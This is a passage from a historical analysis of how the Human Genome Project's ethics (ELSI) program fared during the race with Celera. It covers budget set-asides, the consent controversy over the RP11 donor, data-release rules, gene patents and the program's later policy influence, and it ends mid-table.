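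The secretary's committee also had ties to NIH. Its executive secretary worked in NIH's Office of Science Policy, and the transcript of its fourth meeting (Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetic Testing, 2000) lists Collins as an alternate representing NIH. Government agencies normally have seats on committees of this kind, but Dolan and colleagues conclude that few of the successor bodies were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

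Competition with Celera cannot have caused any of the events of 1996 and 1997. Venter and Perkin-Elmer announced their company in May 1998, more than two years after Andrews resigned and most of a year after the Working Group ended. The genome project was under some time pressure of its own. In April 1996 NIH made its first six awards for pilot sequencing of human DNA, and that December the evaluators remarked on the project's "tight time line". This pressure may have made the project's leaders less patient with the ethics advisers, but the recorded disputes were about policy and autonomy, and nobody complained that the group was slowing down the sequencing. When the new company was announced, ERPEG had been working for ten months and was helping to write the next five-year plan. The secretary's committee on genetic testing received its charter a month later.

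## 1998 to 2003: what happened to the ethics budget during the race

The public project responded to Venter by setting an earlier deadline and putting much more money into sequencing. Its new plan called for a "working draft", which would have gaps and more errors than a finished sequence because the machines would read each stretch only a few times. This let the centres cover the whole genome quickly, then close the gaps and correct the mistakes over the next few years. The agencies announced the draft in June 2000, eighteen months ahead of the new schedule. It covered more than 94 percent of the genome, according to NHGRI's *FY2003 Budget Request*, but only 33 percent was in finished form in February 2001. The finished part had reached 65 percent by January 2002.

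The agencies' accounts show that they did not take money from the ethics program, though they could have. The program's exact share of spending depends on which budget is used as the total. The accounts also suggest that money was the easiest part of the program to protect.

### Where the new money went

Budget figures below are for US government fiscal years, which start on 1 October of the previous calendar year. Fiscal 1999 began five months after Venter's announcement, so it was the first full budget year of the race.

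NHGRI's funding history lists the Human Genome Project separately from the institute's own laboratories, which appear from 1994. NHGRI's funding for the project rose from $171.5 million in 1998 to $226.7 million in 1999. This increase of $55 million, or 32 percent, was the largest in dollars of any year of the project. Funding reached $308.3 million in 2001 and $372.8 million in 2003.

Most of the increase went to large centres. NHGRI spent $71.5 million on 12 research centres in 1998 and $138.8 million on 20 in 1999, raising their share of the project line from 42 to 61 percent. Over the same period, grants for individual research projects fell from $84.0 million to $66.4 million and did not regain their 1998 level until 2002.

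Part of this shift is probably reclassification. The money for project grants fell by a fifth, but their number only fell from 157 to 156, which suggests that NHGRI moved a few very large sequencing grants into the centre category. Even if that explains the whole fall, the centres still gained about $50 million of the $55 million increase.

The growth in sequencing spending had causes besides Celera. NHGRI's spending on centres had already risen by 35 percent in 1998, under a budget that predated the announcement. In its budget request for 2001, the Department of Energy described that year as the fourth of a five-year expansion of its sequencing capacity, so the expansion must have begun in late 1997. Both agencies had planned from the start to do most of their sequencing in the second half of the project. But spending on centres almost doubled in the same year that the agencies brought their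 deadline forward, and Celera very likely contributed to that increase.

DOE had much less new money. Its genome budget was $85.5 million in 1998 and $86.4 million in 2001. It had pooled the genome centres of the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories in a Joint Genome Institute, which took responsibility for chromosomes 5, 16 and 19. To sequence them faster, DOE had to take money from something else.

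### Five percent of what?

NHGRI spent $58.3 million on ethics grants from 1990 to 1999. Its funding history mixes these grants in with others, so the yearly sums come from an appendix to NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000). This was the final report of ERPEG, the outside group that reviewed both agencies' ethics grants from 1997.

The ethics budget was 3.9 percent of the $1,494 million that NHGRI received in those ten years. It was 4.7 percent of the $1,250 million in the project line, which excludes the institute's own laboratories, and 4.9 percent of the $1,196 million left for outside researchers after the cost of administering the grants.

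NHGRI evidently worked from the last of these sums. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) defines the set-aside as at least 5 percent of the "extramural" budget, meaning money for outside researchers. On that base the share stays within about a quarter of a percentage point of 5 percent in every year from 1992, which is too regular to be a coincidence. (Dolan and colleagues give 1991 as the year when it reached 5 percent. These figures put it a year later.)

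The 1993 law could support a stricter reading, since it did not exempt the centre's own laboratories. If those laboratories count, NHGRI fell short every year from 1994, and in 1999 it should have given ethics about $14 million instead of $10.6 million. The actual shortfall would be slightly smaller, because ERPEG counted only grants to outsiders. That left out the Office of Policy and Public Affairs, which NHGRI funded from 1995, and a bioethics office inside its laboratories, which it funded from 1996.

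On this broader base, the ethics share fell from 5.0 percent in 1993 to 3.4 percent in 1995 because Collins's new in-house laboratories went from no budget line to $39.9 million in two years. The drop was much larger than any change during the race with Celera, though nobody cut an ethics grant.

ERPEG's figures stop in 1999. The *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (2005), by the ELSI Research Advisors, who took over from ERPEG at NIH, gives yearly totals from 2000. It also gives growth rates, but they do not match the totals. For 2001, for example, it lists growth of 11.68 percent, while the totals imply 13.1 percent. The advisers seem to have divided each increase by the later year's total instead of the earlier year's. Working back from 2000 on that basis gives $10.57 million for 1999, which agrees with ERPEG's $10.6 million, so one can safely join the two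 series.

An archived Department of Energy website, hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has a misleading table of genome project funding by year. Its NIH column includes NHGRI's own laboratories from 1994 to 1998 but leaves them out from 1999. NIH's funding therefore appears to grow by only 3 percent in 1999, when the project line actually grew by 32 percent. Dividing the ethics grants by these numbers makes the ethics share appear to rise from 3.8 to 4.7 percent in the first year of the race, which did not happen.

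The same website mistakenly lists total spending on ELSI research as "nearly $1 million". The two agencies had spent more than $76 million by the end of 1999, and NHGRI alone had spent about $121 million by the end of 2003.

### The share year by year

The table shows both agencies' ethics spending and its share of each base. DOE's 2001 figure is what the department requested, not what it spent, and its spending figures for 2002 and 2003 are missing.

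| Fiscal year | NHGRI ethics grants ($ million) | % of NHGRI money for outside researchers | % of NHGRI project line | % of all NHGRI money | DOE ethics spending ($ million) | % of DOE genome budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1991 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 1992 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 1993 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
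| 1994 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 1995 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 1996 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1997 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 1998 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 1999 | 10.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 2000 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 2001 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 (request) | 2.8 |
| 2002 | 16.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 | – | – |
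| 2003 | 18.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 | – | – |

NHGRI's ethics grants and its project line both grew by 117 percent between 1998 and 2003, which is how a set-aside is meant to work.

In 1999, ethics grants fell about $400,000 short of 5 percent of the money for outside researchers, the only dip during the race. This probably happened because that money grew by a third in a single year. NHGRI would have needed a third more fundable ethics proposals to keep up, and it could not get them quickly because peer review takes months. By 2000 the share was back at 5.0 percent.

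Nobody in Congress or at NIH cut the ethics share of the budget in these years. But the race was not a very severe test of that share, because it brought the project more money. NHGRI could double its spending on centres and still increase its ethics grants by 28 percent.

The ethics budget was also too small to be much of a temptation. If NHGRI had given all $10.6 million of it to the centres in 1999, their funding would have risen by less than 8 percent. If sequencing sped up in proportion to spending, which is a generous assumption, the centres would have finished a year's work about four weeks early. Four weeks had some value, since the public project and Celera ended in an official tie, but to gain them Collins would have had to either ask Congress to change a law or certify a shortage of good proposals.

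The set-aside probably protected the grants from ordinary competition within NIH. ERPEG found that ethics applications had consistently scored lower in peer review than other NIH applications. It attributed this partly to their subject matter, since a single proposal might involve genetics, law and anthropology, and few reviewers know all three. NIH also assembled a new panel for each round of research applications, so reviewers never developed a common standard. If these proposals had competed directly with sequencing proposals in 1999, many would surely have lost.

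### DOE without a law

No law obliged DOE to spend anything on ethics, and its genome budget was nearly flat, so it had both the freedom and a reason to cut. Its budget request for 2001 shows how it paid for faster sequencing in 2000:

| DOE genome budget ($ million) | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | 50.0 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Research on tools and methods | 38.1 | 26.7 | 28.2 |
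| Ethical, legal and social issues | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Total | 90.7 | 88.9 | 90.3 |

In 2000 the department raised its sequencing budget by $9.5 million, although its total fell by $1.8 million. It cut $11.4 million, or 30 percent, from research on tools and methods, which included work on cheaper and faster sequencing and on finding out what genes do. The ethics program gained about $100,000, which brought it to exactly 3 percent of the total.

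DOE's decision is better evidence than NIH's steady 5 percent, because DOE had to take the money for sequencing from other work. It could legally have cut the whole ethics program, which would have covered about a quarter of the increase, but it took the money from its own technical research instead.

For 2001, DOE requested $115,000 less for ethics and $1.4 million more for the genome program overall, which lowered the planned ethics share to 2.8 percent. But *Biological and Environmental Research*, the department's request for 2002, put the 2001 genome budget at only $86.4 million. If DOE spent the full amount it had requested for ethics, the share was 3.0 percent.

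The Department of Energy was still funding ethics work near the end of the project. In February 2002, it invited applications on genetics in the workplace, the storage of genetic information and tissue, and education (*Human Genome Program*, 2002).

DOE spent about 2.8 percent of its genome budget on ethics over the 1990s, or 2.9 percent excluding 1990, when it had not yet started funding ethics work. ERPEG's report gives total ethics spending as $18.2 million in the text and $18.5 million in the appendix, but the percentage is the same either way.

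So DOE, which had no legal requirement to fund ethics, kept its promise about as well as NIH, which did. The law may still have influenced DOE, because the two programs belonged to one project and published joint plans, and DOE would have looked bad if it had dropped ethics while NIH continued. DOE had already learned this in 1989 from Al Gore, who was vice president from 1993 until January 2001. We can't tell from the race what DOE would have done alone, because there were only two agencies to compare and each was watching the other. The race does show that a public promise can hold for years when outsiders can easily check it and keeping it is cheap.

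### What counted as ethics

A fixed percentage can also become less effective if an agency counts more and more kinds of work toward it, and this happened to a small extent. One of the ethics program's four areas, "education and resources", was meant partly to make the public and health professionals "genetically literate". It supported projects such as GeneClinics, an online reference on medical genetics. Doctors found GeneClinics useful, and better-informed doctors probably do less harm with genetic tests, but a medical institute might well have paid for it without any ethics budget.

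The ELSI Research Advisors broke down NHGRI's ethics spending by type of grant. Regular research grants made up 70 percent of it in 2000, 47 percent in 2002 and 59 percent in 2003. Spending on these grants rose from about $9.3 million in 2000 to $10.6 million in 2003, while the whole ethics budget rose from $13.3 million to $18.0 million, so they received only about a quarter of the growth. The rest went to small research grants, education projects, and a mixed category that included meetings, training and agreements with other agencies.

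None of this was improper, and some of it met a need. ERPEG wanted more small grants, because lawyers and philosophers seldom write the long applications that suit a clinical study. But what the money pays for can change a lot while the ethics share stays at 5 percent. After 2003 NHGRI's advisers apparently thought education was taking too much, since they recommended that the institute stop inviting new education proposals so that the program could concentrate on research.

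### Who ran the grants

The set-aside paid for grants, but the NHGRI staff who solicited, reviewed and monitored them came under a separate administrative line. That line shrank from $6.4 million in 1995 to $5.9 million in 1998, while the project line grew by half. The cut is a likely reason the ethics program was, as ERPEG wrote, "severely understaffed for a number of years". During the race, a third program director joined in 1999 and the administrative line began to grow again. By early 2000 ERPEG considered the staff adequate.

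DOE was worse off than NIH. One person managed its ethics program and two others, although the department had by then supported more than 95 ethics projects. DOE also relied more on its program staff, who arranged the reviews themselves, either by sending a proposal to three experts or by assembling a panel, and then helped decide which projects to fund. At NIH, a separate office chose the reviewers, and program staff attended the review meetings without taking part.

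ERPEG liked the flexibility of this arrangement, but thought that one part-time manager could not plan the program or keep track of its results, so it recommended that the department hire more people. Setting aside three percent of the genome budget for ethics had not led the department to do so, and a larger percentage would have given the same manager more grants to manage.

### Advice on ethics and the pace of sequencing

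ERPEG's eight members included bioethicists, a medical geneticist, an anthropologist and a Presbyterian pastor from Livermore, the home of one of DOE's sequencing laboratories. They were well qualified, but only partly independent of the program they were reviewing. ERPEG was a working group of the agencies' own advisory committees, and its final report cites publications by four of the eight members. Experts with no connection to the program would have been difficult to find, because NIH and DOE had largely created the field.

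The group's charter ran until January 2000. In February the group delivered its report, which recommended a permanent joint body for both agencies. NHGRI set up the ELSI Research Advisors that autumn to advise its own council. So when the two sides announced their drafts at the White House in June 2000, the ethics program apparently had no outside advisory group of its own.

ERPEG did influence the five-year plan of October 1998. It held four meetings before Venter's announcement, and presented draft goals for public comment on 28 and 29 May 1998, less than three weeks after it. Most of the work on the goals must therefore have been done with no thought of Celera. The final version had five:

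- The first was to study the issues raised by the completion of the human sequence and by research on genetic differences between people. ERPEG's sample questions included whether such findings would change ideas about race, and what the patenting and sale of DNA information would mean.
- The second was about genetic tests in health care. One question was whether people whose tests showed resistance to HIV or to the effects of smoking would take more risks.
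- The remaining goals covered uses of genetics outside medicine, its bearing on philosophical and religious views, and the influence of race, ethnicity and economic position on how people use and understand it.

All five goals assumed that sequencing would go ahead to its new deadline. ERPEG's mission gave it no say in when or how fast the centres should sequence, so the ethicists could respond only by starting their studies sooner. But NHGRI issued a call for research on the implications of human genetic variation in 1999, and the centres had their draft by June 2000. Researchers' applications had to pass review before they could begin, so only a few results can have been ready in time.

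Ethics rules governed one part of the sequencing, the consent of DNA donors, but these rules dated from 1996. Elsewhere, ethics researchers and genome scientists had limited contact. ERPEG found that relations had improved over the decade and that some geneticists had started doing ethics research themselves. But it still encountered "indifference or even hostility" among scientists, and noted that ethics had no strong place at the annual genome sequencing meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, which many of the people running the race attended.

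In 2005, the ELSI Research Advisors described mistrust on both sides. Ethics researchers doubted that they could examine genome research critically when the people responsible for its success also oversaw their funding. Geneticists often confused the ethics program with the federal rules on human subjects, and some thought it was trying to slow them down with unnecessary hurdles. But the program could not have slowed the sequencing even if all its grantees had wanted it to, which may be one reason nobody needed to attack its budget.

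The results of the race for the ethics program, on five separate tests, were as follows:

| Test | NIH, with a legal minimum | DOE, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Did the percentage hold? | Yes, at about 5 percent of money for outside researchers, with a small dip in 1999; about 3.9 percent of all NHGRI money | Yes, at about 3 percent up to 2000; later spending is uncertain |
| Did the dollars hold? | Yes, they more than doubled between 1998 and 2003 | Yes, they rose slightly in a flat budget up to 2000 |
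| Were there enough staff? | Not for most of the 1990s; adequate from 1999 | No, one person with two other programs to run |
| Were the advisers independent? | Only partly; the policy-making group had closed before the race, and its successor reviewed grants | Only partly; the same group advised both agencies until early 2000 |
| Could the program affect the schedule? | No | No |

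## 1996 to 2003: how the rivals treated donors, data and patents

Sequencing raised ethical questions that research grants could not settle. The centres needed DNA from people willing to have their genetic information published, and someone had to decide who could use the results and on what terms. The public project adopted rules on donors and data in 1996. After Celera became its rival in May 1998, following the donor rules meant losing time.

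### The rules for donors

The public centres cut a person's DNA into fragments of 100,000 to 200,000 letters and put each fragment into a bacterium, which copied it while multiplying. The resulting clone library held most of one person's genome, and laboratories around the world could work from identical copies.

In the spring of 1996, project members learned that scientists had made several DNA libraries without informed consent or approval from an ethics board. One apparently came from a 19-year-old whose family had donated the body to science but had not specifically agreed to this use. Others were rumoured to contain the DNA of project scientists. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), an investigation published jointly with STAT, reconstructs the episode from interviews and more than 100 documents in NHGRI's archive.

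Collins and Patrinos responded in August with joint rules, the U.S. Department of Energy's *NCHGR-DOE Guidance on Human Subjects Issues in Large-Scale DNA Sequencing*. They wanted the first human sequence to be a mosaic of several people's DNA. Confidentiality was to be "two way", so that scientists would not know who the donors were and donors could not be sure that anyone had used their sample. An ethics board had to approve each new library, and the funding agency had to approve the consent form before anyone recruited donors. The guidance also advised against using laboratory staff as donors.

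The mosaic of several people's DNA was meant to protect donors by reducing interest in any one of them. A person's DNA sequence is unique, so no one could promise permanent anonymity. According to the guidance, the risk of identification would grow if there were very few donors, and there was no scientific reason to take the whole sequence from one person, but the guidance set no maximum share for any donor.

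Ethics advisers probably influenced these rules. A timeline from the U.S. Department of Energy (2022) lists the joint ELSI Working Group's guidelines on consent for large-scale sequencing just before the agencies' own guidance. Collins and Patrinos also consulted other advisers, so it is hard to say how much the group contributed.

### The donor called RP11

On 23 March 1997 Pieter de Jong, who made clone libraries at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York, advertised for volunteers in the local newspaper. Ten men and ten women each met a genetic counsellor, signed a consent form and gave blood. The counsellor numbered the samples without recording whose they were, and de Jong chose one man's sample and one woman's at random. According to the form, "no more than 10% of the eventual DNA sequence" was expected to come from any one donor. De Jong thought at the time that the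 project would combine ten new libraries.

The man's library, RP11, was ready by August 1997. Its large fragments and few gaps made it easier to work with. By September 1998, the project's leaders were planning to take 60 to 90 percent of the human sequence from a single library, and they preferred RP11.

On 20 September, Collins wrote to colleagues that he had felt uneasy ever since one of them found the 10 percent wording. He noted that "expect" did not strictly forbid a larger share, but asked, "how far can we push this?" The wording should not have been a surprise, because the 1996 guidance required the agency to approve the form in advance. NHGRI's leaders had also received emails about the same form in July 1997, when federal health officials objected to a clause in which donors gave up any claim to profits.

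Asking RP11 for new consent would have meant contacting all ten men, because nobody knew which one he was. In October Collins joined a conference call with de Jong and the chair of Roswell Park's ethics board. According to handwritten notes, he said that a 10 percent limit would devastate the project's momentum. On 27 October the board voted unanimously against contacting the men.

LoTempio, Donohue and colleagues (2025) reproduce the board's reasons in *Ethics choices during the Human Genome Project reflected their policy world*. The board argued that the form had stated an expectation, not a guarantee, and that the sequence would still come from several people, whose shares would change as the project added more. Donors had agreed to a permanent cell line, which the board treated as consent to "anything", including sequencing the whole genome. It judged that the risk of identification was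 not much greater above 10 percent than at 10 percent. It feared that searching for the men would expose them, and it considered unwarranted delay unethical because the genome would help patients.

When the project published its draft in February 2001, RP11 had supplied just over 74 percent of it. The draft met some of the 1996 rules better than others:

| Rule in the 1996 guidance | What happened |
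|---|---|
| Take the first sequence from multiple donors | There were several, but one supplied about three quarters |
| Do not recruit laboratory staff | De Jong's own DNA made up more than 9 percent, from libraries he had made in 1993 |
| Use older libraries only for small amounts | Six of them supplied roughly 13 to 16 percent together |
| Obtain ethics board approval | Roswell Park's board approved RP11; Collins could not confirm approval for the libraries outside the top eight |
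| Keep donors' identities secret in both directions | This held for RP11, but de Jong knew that he was a donor |

The scientific paper listed RP11's percentage, so the project did not hide how much it had relied on one man. But the paper described the donors as anonymous people chosen by a kind of lottery, which was not true of several older libraries. It also did not mention the consent form's 10 percent figure.

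### Whether Celera was the cause

Collins and Eric Green, who was NHGRI's director by 2024, told Undark that the reasons were mainly technical. People's genomes differ in places by large insertions or deletions, so joining sequence from ten people would have caused more errors than using one. RP11 was also the best library and the furthest along in preparation.

Other leaders of the project disagree. Robert Waterston, who ran one of the largest centres, recalls blending as a minor consideration and time as the main problem. "We didn't have a second library to go to," he said. Two of his former colleagues also remember a shortage of libraries. De Jong thinks the project relied on RP11 mostly because "they didn't want to lose the race", and Patrinos said, "We were panicking." Collins denies that Celera was the driving factor and says the hurry was to help patients.

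RP11 was good and was ready first for reasons unrelated to Celera, since de Jong's laboratory began distributing it nine months before Venter's announcement. It would probably have supplied a large part of the sequence even without Celera. But its quality and early availability are not enough to explain why it supplied 74 percent of the draft. About a quarter came from other libraries, so the centres could evidently combine them, and de Jong says that his later libraries were good too. He had not finished the second library by September 1998. A group at the California Institute of Technology had finished one under the new rules by October, but it told the Department of Energy that month that it had heard there was no longer much interest in new libraries.

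The recollections are more than 25 years old, and everyone involved has a reputation to protect. Documents from 1998 are better evidence, and show Collins worrying about momentum and the board counting delay as a harm. I think the race very probably turned RP11 from the largest contributor into the dominant one, and made waiting for more libraries or asking for new consent seem too slow. Without Celera, RP11's share might still have passed 10 percent, but the project would have had time to do something about it.

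### Whether it wronged the donor

LoTempio and colleagues argue that the volunteers were not misled. Americans had little legal protection against genetic discrimination in the 1990s, so keeping donors anonymous mattered more than updating them about percentages. Notes from the October discussions record that no participant had questioned the 10 percent and that volunteers were excited to take part. Some even wanted the project to use their DNA for the whole sequence.

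Several ethicists who spoke to Undark were unconvinced. Paul Appelbaum of Columbia University thought a reasonable person would read the form as a promise to use no more than 10 percent. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, said he would have at least checked whether the ten men were in the phone book. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno said the project should have asked the volunteers again, though he later co-wrote the article defending it. One of his three co-authors works at NHGRI.

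The board was right that a larger share added little risk, since anyone with a sample of the man's DNA could have matched it to 7 percent of the sequence as easily as to 70. But this means the 10 percent limit was weak protection, and the volunteers had been told it would help protect them. As LoTempio and colleagues concede, the board also ignored the 1996 guidance's point that people would have more reason to look for a donor who supplied most of the genome.

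Appelbaum also thought it odd that the head of the sponsoring agency had discussed the case directly with the board's chair, because a funder can easily pressure a board without meaning to. Collins agrees that the call was unusual but says the situation justified it, and he does not believe he put any pressure on the board.

Misha Angrist, who has put his own genome online, criticises the preoccupation with secrecy in Undark's *The Perverse Legacy of Participation in Human Genomic Research* (2024). He suspects that Collins would have objected just as strongly if a donor had been able to recognise his own DNA in the published genome. By 2024 the most widely used versions of the reference genome still took more than 70 percent of their sequence from the donor known as RP11, and nobody from the project had tried to tell that donor. Collins and Green say the 1998 decision does not permit telling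 him.

### Celera's donors

The 1996 guidance covered researchers funded by NIH or DOE, so it did not bind Celera. The company had its own ethics board, whose members included Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Russo's *Negotiating the Human Genome*, Caplan also sat on Celera's scientific advisory board. He worked outside the company, but because he advised it on its science, he was not a fully independent judge of it. No law required Celera to reserve money for ethics, and Undark's investigation gives no figure for what the company spent.

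Celera reported in 2001 that its sequence came from five unnamed donors. In April 2002, three months after leaving the company, Venter announced that most of the DNA was his own. He said he had been curious about his own genome. The original plan was to choose donors at random from a pool of 20 people of five ethnicities, according to Techdirt's *Celera Genome Is Craig Venter's* (2002), a blog post that is weak evidence for the details. Progress Educational Trust's *Venter claims human genome is his own* reports that some Celera scientists were dismayed and said he had subverted agreements about anonymity.

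Unlike RP11, Venter certainly knew what he was agreeing to. He was wrong to use his position to get around a selection process that was supposed to be impartial. The public project's guidance had advised against staff donors, partly because people might see the choice as elitist. But the public sequence also contained de Jong's DNA. Venter disclosed his part 14 months after publication, while de Jong's became widely known only in 2024.

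### Daily release

The rivals disagreed more openly about data. The public project's rule came from Waterston and John Sulston, the head of the Sanger Centre, who had sequenced the roundworm together and were used to sharing unfinished work. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, they proposed that centres automatically release every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters, preferably each day, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the idea to the practical needs of the worm project, where sharing helped laboratories avoid duplicating work and check one another's quality. Supporters also argued that large, publicly funded centres should not get a private head start on using the sequence.

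Venter opposed the Bermuda data-release rule in 1996, two years before he had a company to protect. He and his colleague Mark Adams wrote in *Science* that researchers should be cautious about releasing unreviewed results, and that a policy suited to a few big centres should not apply to every laboratory. Maynard Olson, who ran a public sequencing centre and had no interest in patenting sequences, agreed with much of this. He boycotted the Bermuda meeting and complained of an "unwise conversion of a technical issue into a moral one."

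The public centres did not always keep to the rule. In 1997 technical problems meant that some were releasing data only every three months, the interval Venter later promised for Celera. But the funders objected to deliberate delays. The German research ministry had planned to give a group of drug and chemical companies three months' privileged access to its scientists' data. Collins and Patrinos warned in March 1997 that this would put Germany outside the Human Genome Project, and by early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing centres from the plan.

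At the House hearing in June 1998, Collins argued that Celera's promise to release its data for free was not binding. New managers or unhappy shareholders could end the releases, leaving the public without a genome of its own. Celera argued that it was using private money to produce the sequence faster and needed something to sell. Both arguments were reasonable, but Collins's gave Congress a reason to keep paying for a project that a company had offered to make redundant. Waterston doubts that the Bermuda rule would have had the same impact without Celera.

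Daily release also helped Celera, which used the public data. The public side kept the rule anyway, and in 2000 NHGRI extended it to sequence produced by the shotgun method. So the race strengthened the public side's commitment to releasing data while weakening its commitment to donors. The likely reason is that daily release took little time from sequencing and won the project political support, while holding RP11 to 10 percent would have meant waiting for new libraries.

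There is also some evidence that the rule was good for science. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes first sequenced under the Bermuda rule with genes held under Celera's database restrictions. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, she found that the freely released genes had 20 to 30 percent more scientific citations, with a similar increase in the development of diagnostic tests.

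### Patents

The quarrel over patents began in 1991, when NIH applied for patents on gene fragments that Venter, then an NIH scientist, had sequenced from the human brain. The patent office rejected the first applications in 1992, and NIH abandoned them in 1994. Critics feared that companies would claim genes whose function they did not understand, and that anyone studying those genes would then need permission from many owners.

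Daily release made such patent claims harder, because a published sequence is no longer new. NIH could not simply forbid patents, since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities and other grantees the right to patent what they invent with federal money. In April 1996 NIH told its sequencing centres that raw sequence of unknown function was "inappropriate material for patent filing", and that it would monitor what they filed.

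Venter told Congress in 1998 that Celera would not seek broad patents on gene fragments like those NIH had sought earlier. He said it would seek patents only on well-studied genes, as its business plan called for. The public side's view was fairly close, since most people at Bermuda did not object to patents on genes with a demonstrated use. Scientists in the public project obtained many patents on genetic material, though apparently not on raw sequence. American law also gave inventors a year after publication to apply. The two sides disagreed mainly over access to the data, and the rhetoric of 1998 exaggerated their difference on patents.

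On 14 March 2000, President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called for rapid release of raw genome data. The White House press secretary misunderstood the statement, and investors misread it as an attack on all gene patents. Biotechnology shares on the NASDAQ index had their second-largest daily fall up to that time. Whether natural human DNA could be patented remained legally unsettled until the US Supreme Court ruled on it in 2013.

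### What the ethicists decided

ELSI researchers seem to have had little influence on the data rule. Maxson Jones and colleagues credit the worm biologists who proposed it and the administrators at NIH and the Wellcome Trust who enforced it. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, got advice from the legal scholars Rebecca Eisenberg and Robert Merges before he dropped the patent applications, but he asked them as patent experts.

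The hospital's ethics board was formally responsible for the decision on RP11, and federal rules would have required such a board even without the ELSI program. The ELSI Working Group had closed the year before the vote, and its successor, ERPEG, had no mandate over how the centres obtained their DNA. Undark's account does not mention anyone consulting ERPEG.

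## 2000 to 2026: what the share produced and whether it lasted

The ethics grants had little influence on how either side sequenced the genome. NHGRI and Dolan and colleagues, however, credit the program with three later results: a 2008 law against genetic discrimination, NIH's rules on genetic data, and a 2013 Supreme Court ruling against patents on natural genes. Both sources have an interest in showing that the program succeeded, so the evidence linking the grants to each result needs checking.

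### From grants to laws and rules

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars American health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. An early step toward the law was a DOE-funded study of genetic discrimination by Paul Billings and others, published in March 1992. Other journal articles had cited it 138 times by 2000, according to the final report of the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group (ERPEG), *A Review and Analysis of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* (2000). But ERPEG did not treat the number as proof of quality. Critics had attacked the study's method, and ERPEG suspected that people cited it because it was an early study of a controversial subject, when there was little other data.

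DOE also paid George Annas of Boston University to draft a model Genetic Privacy Act. Congress never passed it, but it prompted a lot of state legislation.

The best documented results on discrimination came from meetings rather than grants. ERPEG counted the talks with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the 1995 workshop on health insurance among the program's main achievements, but noted that the research grants did not directly pay for such activities. So part of the credit belongs to people whose work the 5 percent rule did not protect.

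The link between the grants and GINA, which came 12 years after the health insurance law of 1996, is the weakest in the chain. NHGRI claims only that ELSI scholarship "contributed momentum", which seems about right. The research had helped make genetic discrimination a recognised problem, and detailed proposals for dealing with it already existed when Congress acted. But patients' groups and NIH officials had also pressed for protection since the 1990s, and Congress might have passed a similar law without the grants. GINA left out life insurance, although DOE had funded research on how life insurers viewed genetic data.

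The evidence is stronger for the rules on research, because NIH both paid for the studies and wrote many of the rules. One problem was consent for research on stored blood and tissue, which often came from people who had never been asked about genetic studies. DOE funded an early study of privacy in DNA banks, and NIH funded one at the University of Iowa on consent for using stored samples. In 1994 NIH's ethics program and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a workshop on the subject, and the participants published recommendations in December 1995. Critics at first called the recommendations too restrictive, but ERPEG reported that by 2000 many were becoming standard practice. ERPEG also said the workshop could not have taken place without the earlier studies. That may be too strong, but the studies do seem to have influenced the workshop.

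ERPEG also praised the 1996 guidance on DNA donors as a model for other projects, although the sequencing centres had followed only part of it.

A later example is NIH's Genomic Data Sharing Policy, which sets out how researchers must share genetic data and protect the people it came from. NHGRI reports that NIH used ELSI research on balancing privacy against scientific usefulness when it developed the policy. NHGRI's summary names no study, so this link relies on the agency's own account. The policy's requirements were still in place in May 2026, according to *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026), a presentation by NHGRI's acting director.

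The route to the patent ruling was longer. In the 1990s DOE funded the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg's work on genomic patents. In 2002 and 2003 NHGRI paid for a pilot survey of how North American universities license their inventions, and an Institute of Medicine committee used the data in its work on genomic patents, according to the ELSI Research Advisors. In September 2004 NHGRI began funding a centre at Duke University under Robert Cook-Deegan, the physician who had studied the genome project for Congress's technology office. The centre studied how patents and other restrictions affect the flow of genetic information. It received about $950,000 in its first year, part of it from DOE.

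Dolan and colleagues write that ELSI findings informed a report by the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society, and that the report became part of the evidence in the case against Myriad Genetics, which held patents on two breast cancer genes. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that isolating a natural stretch of DNA does not make it an invention. The Court still allowed patents on cDNA, the laboratory-made copies that Watson and Healy had quarrelled over.

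But the Court mainly decided what counts as an invention, whereas much of the ELSI research was about how patents affected science and patients. That research may have done more to make gene patents controversial than to decide the case. Until it closed in 2011, the committee in the middle of the chain also gave the researchers a route into policy that the grants alone did not provide.

### The verdict of 2000

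By the end of 1999 the two agencies had supported at least 285 projects, which had produced about 625 articles, books, broadcasts, curricula and other works. ERPEG divided the projects into four areas. The table's counts combine research grants, education grants and conferences.

| Area | NHGRI | DOE |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and fair use of genetic information | 48 | 25 |
| Genetics in medical practice | 75 | A few, shared with NHGRI |
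| Ethics of genetic research | 25 | 24 |
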